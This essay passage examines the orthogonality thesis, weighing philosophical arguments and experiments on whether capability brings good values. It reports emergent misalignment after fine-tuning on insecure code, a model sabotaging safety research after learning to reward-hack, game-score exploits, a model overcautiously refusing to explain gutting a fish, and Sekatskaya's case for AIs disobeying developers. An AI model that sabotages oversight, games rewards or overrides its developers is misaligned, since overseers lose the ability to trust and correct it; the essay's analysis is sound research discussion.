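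A critic can strengthen the rejoinder by no longer treating internalism as a claim about the meaning of "sincere". *Meta-ethics and AI* allows that the link between judgement and motivation might be metaphysical rather than conceptual. Perhaps moral facts, by their nature, move any mind that fully grasps them. A machine with only the substitute belief would then not fully grasp the moral facts, and anything that made it fully grasp them would also change what it wanted. Dung's reply doesn't work against this version, because the critic is no longer making a claim about how to describe an unmoved machine.

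The critic would still have to show that a machine can't become extremely good at planning without fully grasping moral facts. Bostrom replies to this kind of view that such a machine could lack a faculty needed to grasp them. Even a full grasp might not be enough if the motive it produced could be weak. The critic needs evidence about how minds work to show that great planning skill requires moral insight, or that the resulting motive always outweighs the machine's other motives.

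In a summary of his paper, Dung uses the reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal of the pill to explain why a machine might know all about ethics and still keep its goal. The reasoning works if the machine can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals. It won't persuade someone who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, so Dung needs his argument about internalism to answer them.

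### A recent defence of moral discovery

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful. She compares moral truth to mathematics, where humans, AIs and extraterrestrials would all reach the same result by a correct proof. If moral truths are real in the same way, she argues, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will come to share moral values. She isn't certain, because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

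The comparison with mathematics mainly supports the premise that moral truths are knowable. Two mathematicians can agree about every theorem on prime numbers while one uses the theorems to protect bank accounts and the other uses them to break in. Sekatskaya needs the further premise that AIs act on the moral truths they discover to get from shared moral beliefs to shared goals.

She admits that people can break a moral law, though not a physical one, and she thinks we deserve praise and blame only because we are able to do wrong. She expects future AIs to be free in the same way. This makes her position more attractive in one respect, since an AI that did right would do so voluntarily. But such an AI could also recognise its obligations and ignore them, so the overriding premise isn't guaranteed to hold. She seems to forget this when she says that an AI would depart from human values only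 where they fail to match the objective ones. A free agent might also depart from human values because it chose to do wrong.

The protective premise isn't secure on her view either. If an AI discovers that the values its developers gave it conflict with the true ones, Sekatskaya thinks it will be morally obligated to disobey. She also thinks it would reject any list of values that treats it as a mere tool. This needn't lead to violence, and she proposes a social contract between humans and AIs as a better way to live together. Still, on her account moral discovery might lead an AI to refuse to do what people want, whereas those who hope it will make AI safe usually imagine that it will keep AI on their side.

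### Putting numbers on the premises

Häggström accepts that the chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk of disaster, but he doesn't say by how much. A rough calculation shows which premises matter most.

Dung reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If we treat these shares as probabilities and assume that the two views are independent, the chance that both are true is about 27%:

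0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27

The other inputs here are invented. Say there is a 0.9 chance that the moral truth is knowable and the machine learns it in time, a 0.2 chance that the resulting motive outweighs all others, and a 0.8 chance that acting on the truth protects humans. The chance that all the premises hold is then about 4%:

0.27 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.04

Suppose that Häggström's estimate of about 10% is the risk of an existential catastrophe if at least one of the premises fails, and that there is no risk if they all hold. The overall risk is then:

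10% × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 9.6%

If we change only the chance of overriding force, from 0.2 to 1, the chance that all the premises hold rises to about 19% and the risk falls to about 8.1%.

Independence is a bad assumption here. Dung notes that being a moral realist makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist, so fewer than 27% of the specialists probably hold both views. The two survey figures alone put the share somewhere between 6.5%, if the groups overlap as little as possible, and 41%, if every internalist is also a realist. The table gives the resulting risk for each case, along with the case in which both views are certainly true:

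| Chance that realism and internalism are both true | Risk if overriding force is 0.2 | Risk if overriding force is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 27% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 41% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 8.6% | 2.8% |

Even if moral realism and internalism were both true, the risk would fall only to 8.6% unless moral motives also usually outweighed competing ones. A critic of the thesis who wants to reassure people would therefore do better to argue that moral motives are strong than to argue again for moral realism.

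The survey figures are only rough evidence, because they count how many philosophers lean towards a view, which isn't the same as the probability that it is true. Many of the internalists accept only a weaker version, on which a machine might not be motivated at all, so 41.18% is too high for the strong version that the argument needs. Häggström himself is unsure how to assign probabilities to metaethical claims, since they may not be the kind of factual claim that standard decision theory deals with.

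The calculation uses 10% as the risk if the premises fail, but Häggström offers it as his estimate of the overall risk. If he has already allowed for the chance that machines will discover morality and obey it, reducing his figure again counts that chance twice. With a 4% chance that all the premises hold, an overall risk of 10% would imply a risk of about 10.4% if they fail.

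## How to weigh claims that intelligence and good values go together in practice

Some critics accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but doubt that anyone will build one. They think intelligence and good values tend to develop together, so a very capable AI with terrible goals would be a rare accident. This objection is compatible with the weaker versions of the descriptive claim, which concern what is possible. But it challenges another premise that the case for AI risk needs, that a powerful AI is reasonably likely to have a harmful goal.

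A pattern can hold in one group and fail in another, depending on what causes it. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they are older, which gives us no reason to expect taller adults to read better. If intelligent people or capable AI systems tend to behave well, we need to ask why, and whether the same cause would operate in a much more intelligent machine.

### Learning about people by predicting them

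The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that there may be "a root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations. If so, removing a machine's ability to respond to ethical considerations would seriously damage its ability to respond to evidence. People often imagine instead that engineers will finish building an intelligent machine and then add moral principles, which someone could later remove without making the machine less intelligent.

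Railton asks whether an AI could pick up ethical distinctions from human life in much the way children do, just as language models picked up grammar without anyone programming it in. Babies get very little explicit teaching about language, but within weeks they form expectations about which sounds follow which, and unusual sequences surprise them. By nine months they can work out people's goals from what they do. Other people are the most important things in a baby's surroundings, so she can't predict much without modelling them. She may begin by assuming that everyone is like her, but she predicts better once she represents what others want and believe separately from what she does. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or hurts someone.

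Railton also cites evidence about adults. Research finds that psychopaths, despite their reputation for cold brilliance, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and predicting bad outcomes, including for themselves. "Machiavellian" people, who exploit others, can be intelligent and successful, but he points out that exploiting a community is easier than building one that is good at gaining knowledge. A fleet of self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive more safely than one in which each car uses its data to get ahead of the others.

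The evidence about psychopaths is suggestive, but one disorder might damage both conscience and impulse control without either depending on the other. The point about communities also leaves open who belongs to them. AIs could share data generously with each other while ignoring people, just as bank robbers can be loyal to their gang.

A bigger gap lies between modelling people and caring about them. Railton thinks an AI could have a kind of empathy without human feelings if it modelled people's inner states well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. A good con artist models people well but gives their goals no intrinsic weight. The research on infants helps explain how a machine might learn to model people. To show that good values come with this skill, Railton would need evidence that a learner that gives people's goals no weight ends up worse at predicting people.

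Dung agrees that Railton's view, if true, would undermine the case for AI risk, even though it is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. He replies that a superintelligence could reason superbly about morality without caring about it. This reply is somewhat hasty, because Railton's "sensitivity to ethical concerns" includes responding to them appropriately as well as detecting them. Railton's proposal about how minds learn is empirical, and one way to test it would be to give a capable system worse values and see whether it also became less capable.

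### Scientists under Nazism

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson appeals to history in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He therefore rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

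Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical version has to give up the idea that education makes people morally better. If knowledge only helped people reach their goals, we should want everyone whose values we dislike to stay ignorant. He thinks education has also improved people's goals by widening their sympathies, and that it helped to abolish slavery.

Aaronson admits that some Nazis had PhDs and prestigious professorships, but says that most of them were mediocrities. They resented better colleagues who despised Hitler's ideology, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. The Allies had Bohr, Fermi, Turing and many others. Aaronson regards the war as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people.

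This is a poor test of whether intelligence improves people's values. The Nazis drove Jewish scientists out, so many of the people on Aaronson's list couldn't have worked for Hitler even if they had wanted to. Their presence on the Allied side is evidence of persecution. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had some excellent physicists.

The argument about education is better, but schools do more than make children cleverer. They also teach children to share and take turns, and they work with children who already have some sympathy for other people. Someone can therefore believe that reading novels makes people kinder without expecting it to have that effect on a program that has no such sympathy to begin with.

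Suppose Aaronson is right that the angle is less than 90 degrees. We can treat the correlation between intelligence and good values as the cosine of the angle, and assume that both traits follow a bell curve. For someone who is cleverer than exactly 99% of people, the chance of having worse values than average is then:

| Angle | Correlation | Chance of worse-than-average values |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
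| 80° | 0.17 | 34% |
| 70° | 0.34 | 20% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 9% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1% |

An angle of 70 degrees would be a substantial correlation by the standards of psychology, but one in five of these very clever people would still have worse values than average. The chance of worse values would be lower for a mind with a bigger lead in intelligence, but only if the pattern among humans also held for machines, which is what the two sides disagree about.

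Aaronson has since become less confident. In a 2025 blog post about a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In the comments, he explains orthogonality, applied to humans, as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this, because it is only about what is possible.

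### Values as a filter on what to notice

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues more generally that knowledge and values evolved together and that neither works well alone. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it is poisonous. Values also direct an animal's attention to the few things around it that matter.

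Heylighen thinks that any intelligent system needs a filter like this because of the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every sequence of events that might be relevant. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in this many ways:

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

A 500-word answer that draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Language models go straight to plausible continuations instead of searching through all of these. They learn what is plausible from human writing, and most authors try to be acceptable to their readers, so the models learn ordinary values along with facts. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He thinks a model is practically certain not to complete "Killing innocent people is" with "a type of motor sport", and that it would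 never suggest using human flesh if you asked it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible.

He adds that if a company forced a model to care only about paperclips, the frame problem would return. The model would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and every way to remove each one. It would never finish, so he thinks it would almost certainly never become powerful enough to exterminate anyone.

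The chess example counts against this. Chess programs easily beat the best humans, and their only goal is to win. They don't examine 10⁸⁸ games, because they have learned which moves are worth examining. An agent does need a filter, but only one that picks out what matters for its own goal, as a burglar notices open windows. The agent also doesn't have to list every possible obstacle to defeat an opponent who can't list them either.

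Whether a continuation is plausible also depends on the context. Human writing includes thrillers, propaganda and ransom notes, and a different prompt or some extra training can make their style the plausible one. Heylighen recognises part of this problem. He thinks models need guardrails to stop them from helping users build bombs, or from trying to save a user's job by blackmailing the boss.

Heylighen also argues that language models have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone, because they get their goals from users. If he is right, this is a separate reason for optimism, because the models would be safe for lack of ambitions, not because intelligence had given them good ones.

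### Changing the reward and keeping the learner

Dung argues that current AI research already separates goals from the ability to reach them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Programmers decide what earns a reward, and the learning method stays the same whatever they decide.

One very simple method keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings. After each attempt, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

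new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose programmers give a medical robot 100 points whenever it administers the right dose. Its estimate for that action starts at 0, rises to 10, then to 19, and reaches about 65 after ten attempts. If they instead give it 100 points for administering a fatal dose, its estimate for the fatal dose goes through the same numbers, because the formula that updates the estimate contains nothing about patients.

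Real systems are far more complicated, but Dung thinks researchers can train them to become excellent at earning almost any reward. He points to systems that exploited flaws in video games to collect points by doing something meaningless, such as moving in circles forever. Getting better at earning points didn't make these systems any more likely to play the game as its designers intended.

Dung admits several limits:

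- The reward can't be too rare, because a system that almost never receives one has little to learn from.
- The argument may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. Some philosophers think that a system trained only to copy correct answers can't have goals at all.
- Nobody knows whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, then those abilities would indirectly restrict the system's goals.

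The last of these is compatible with Railton's view. Perhaps a machine can become good at nearly everything only by working with people for years, and perhaps only certain rewards would lead it to do that. Results from video games can't settle this, because a system can get a high score without working with anyone.

Dung also treats the reward as the system's final goal, on the view that to have a goal is to show a certain pattern of behaviour. But several goals can fit the same behaviour in training. A robot that earns points by reaching a green door at the end of a corridor might be looking for green things, doors or the ends of corridors. Researchers would have to move the door to find out. So programmers can change the reward at will without knowing which goal they will get. This weakens Dung's claim that the reward fixes the goal, but it gives little reason to expect the goal to be a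 good one.

### Training a model to write unsafe code

Both sides can cite a surprising experiment from 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some extra training on a narrow task. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has security holes, without mentioning them.

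When asked about other subjects, the model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, according to the summary of the experiment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the users in the training examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent bad intention rather than from the code itself.

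The connection between unsafe code and praise for tyranny probably comes from human writing, rather than from the training reversing whatever OpenAI had done to make the model polite. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, explains in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* that his team repeated it with base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. These showed the same effect, and more strongly when the team evaluated both kinds of model in the same way.

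In *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson describes the result as if the training had moved the model along a single line in its concepts, running from good to evil. He finds this fairly encouraging, because developers who push a model towards good behaviour in one area may improve it everywhere. The same line also makes it easier than people thought to build an evil AI.

Soligo (2025) presented a more direct test in a seminar at Imperial College London. A language model represents the text it has read so far as long lists of numbers. Soligo compared these numbers for misaligned and aligned answers, and called the difference a "misalignment vector". Adding the vector to a model's numbers while it ran made the model behave badly, and removing it from a misaligned model made that model behave well again. The vector contains 5,120 numbers, in a model with 14 billion parameters.

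These experiments show that one kind of bad behaviour goes with others, but not that intelligence goes with goodness. According to the summary Willison quoted, the effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for writing code. But that comparison measures how strongly the bad behaviour spreads after the training, not whether more intelligent models have better values. If anything, the experiments support Dung's view, since a small change turned a capable, well-behaved model into a capable, badly behaved one. A defender of Railton could reply that the change may also have made the model less capable. To settle that, researchers would have to compare how well it solves hard problems before and after the change. If the misaligned model does just as well, Railton's idea that nobody can remove good values without serious damage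 looks doubtful, at least for models of this kind.

The experiments also measure behaviour, not final goals. A model that outputs "humans should be enslaved" may have no plan to enslave anyone. Aaronson suggests it may have learned only the difference between playing good characters and playing evil ones. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples can undo the change, which also makes it look more like a role than a deep commitment.

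The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a similar answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* It treats the result as only slightly good news, for two reasons. First, a model's concept of goodness is probably a bit wrong, and a superintelligence that pursued it very hard might do terrible things. One early model, for example, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving what it does, just as an actor can understand saintliness well enough to play a saint without being one.

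### Cheating, sabotage and coherent preferences

Betley's team deliberately chose harmful training examples, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that something similar could happen in a more ordinary way. Its researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Evans told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the model generalised from this cheating to broader misalignment. Anthropic reported that when the model was asked to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider bad behaviour, although the model still cheated.

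Sabotage is better evidence about goals than an alarming answer to a question, because the model has to work out what would get in the researchers' way and then do it. But a model that sabotages research could still have many different final goals, or none that lasts beyond the task. Like the experiment on unsafe code, the study mainly connects one disposition, cheating, with another, sabotage. It also finds that ordinary training can produce cheating by accident, and that sabotage depends partly on how the model interprets its cheating.

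In *Utility Engineering*, another study from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were coherent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should prefer A to C. Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. This connects capability with the coherence of a model's goals, but perfectly coherent preferences can still be appalling, as the paperclip maximiser's would be. Some of the models valued people's lives differently depending on which country the people lived in. The study also measured what models chose when asked, and a model might act differently when carrying out a task.

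### Why the most capable models may behave best

A simpler argument for optimism is that newer models seem both smarter and nicer. A participant in *Dialogue*, a published conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept, claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it is to be good. The participant had previously treated AlphaZero, which learned to play board games brilliantly without learning any ethics, as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability.

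Intelligence and good values do seem to be correlated. Simon Myers and Jim Everett, who study how people judge character, cite growing evidence that more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. But in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), they attribute this largely to developers' safety work, such as training models on human ratings of their answers and hiring people to try to make them misbehave. The companies that build the most capable models also spend heavily on this work, so it could explain the correlation even if intelligence itself doesn't improve a model's values.

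Myers and Everett say that a highly capable model without safety training doesn't show the same moral alignment. That is important evidence against the idea that intelligence is enough to produce good values. Intelligence may still matter, because a more capable model may learn more from the same safety training than a less capable one. To separate the effects of intelligence and training, researchers could give models of different abilities the same safety training, and give equally capable models different amounts of it. They would also have to check whether the models act on their stated moral views when given a reason not to.

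None of this evidence bears on the normative claim, which is about what reason requires. If every highly capable model turned out to be kind, that might only be because developers had trained them to be kind. And if every such model turned out to be cruel, reason could still require kindness, because the models might all share the same error.

Today's language models all learn from human writing, so their agreement about morality is no more surprising than agreement among pupils who used the same textbook. Aaronson makes the same point about his "evil vector", which he doesn't consider evidence for moral realism because the models have presumably just picked up what people generally regard as good and evil. If machines that had learned about the world in completely different ways all arrived at the same moral goals, one explanation might be that they had all discovered a moral truth.

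### What people infer from a clever machine

Myers and Everett's own question is whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one. They ran nine preregistered studies on this with 3,895 participants in total. (Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan before they collect the data, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.)

We have reason to expect people to make this inference. Psychologists have found that people judge others mainly by whether they mean well and are competent, and that these judgements affect each other. In a 2018 study that Myers and Everett describe, people rated someone who had behaved immorally as less competent, even though they said that moral character shouldn't affect how well a person does a job. But another study found that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from brain-enhancing technology.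 AI is also artificial, so it isn't obvious in advance whether people will associate its intelligence with good or bad values.

Studies like these are evidence about how people judge AI. Even if all 3,895 participants had thought that a cleverer AI must be kinder, the AI could still be a paperclip maximiser. And if people do make this inference out of habit, that doesn't show that their conclusion is false. The studies can still help predict when people will trust an AI that they shouldn't.

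The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment, as Myers and Everett note. They therefore go too far when they also write that, given the thesis, an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals.

Their practical warning doesn't depend on this. They point out that people who infer morality from intelligence could be roughly right about today's AI systems for the wrong reason. That inference would fail if competition led companies to spend less on safety, or if someone released an equally intelligent model without safety training.
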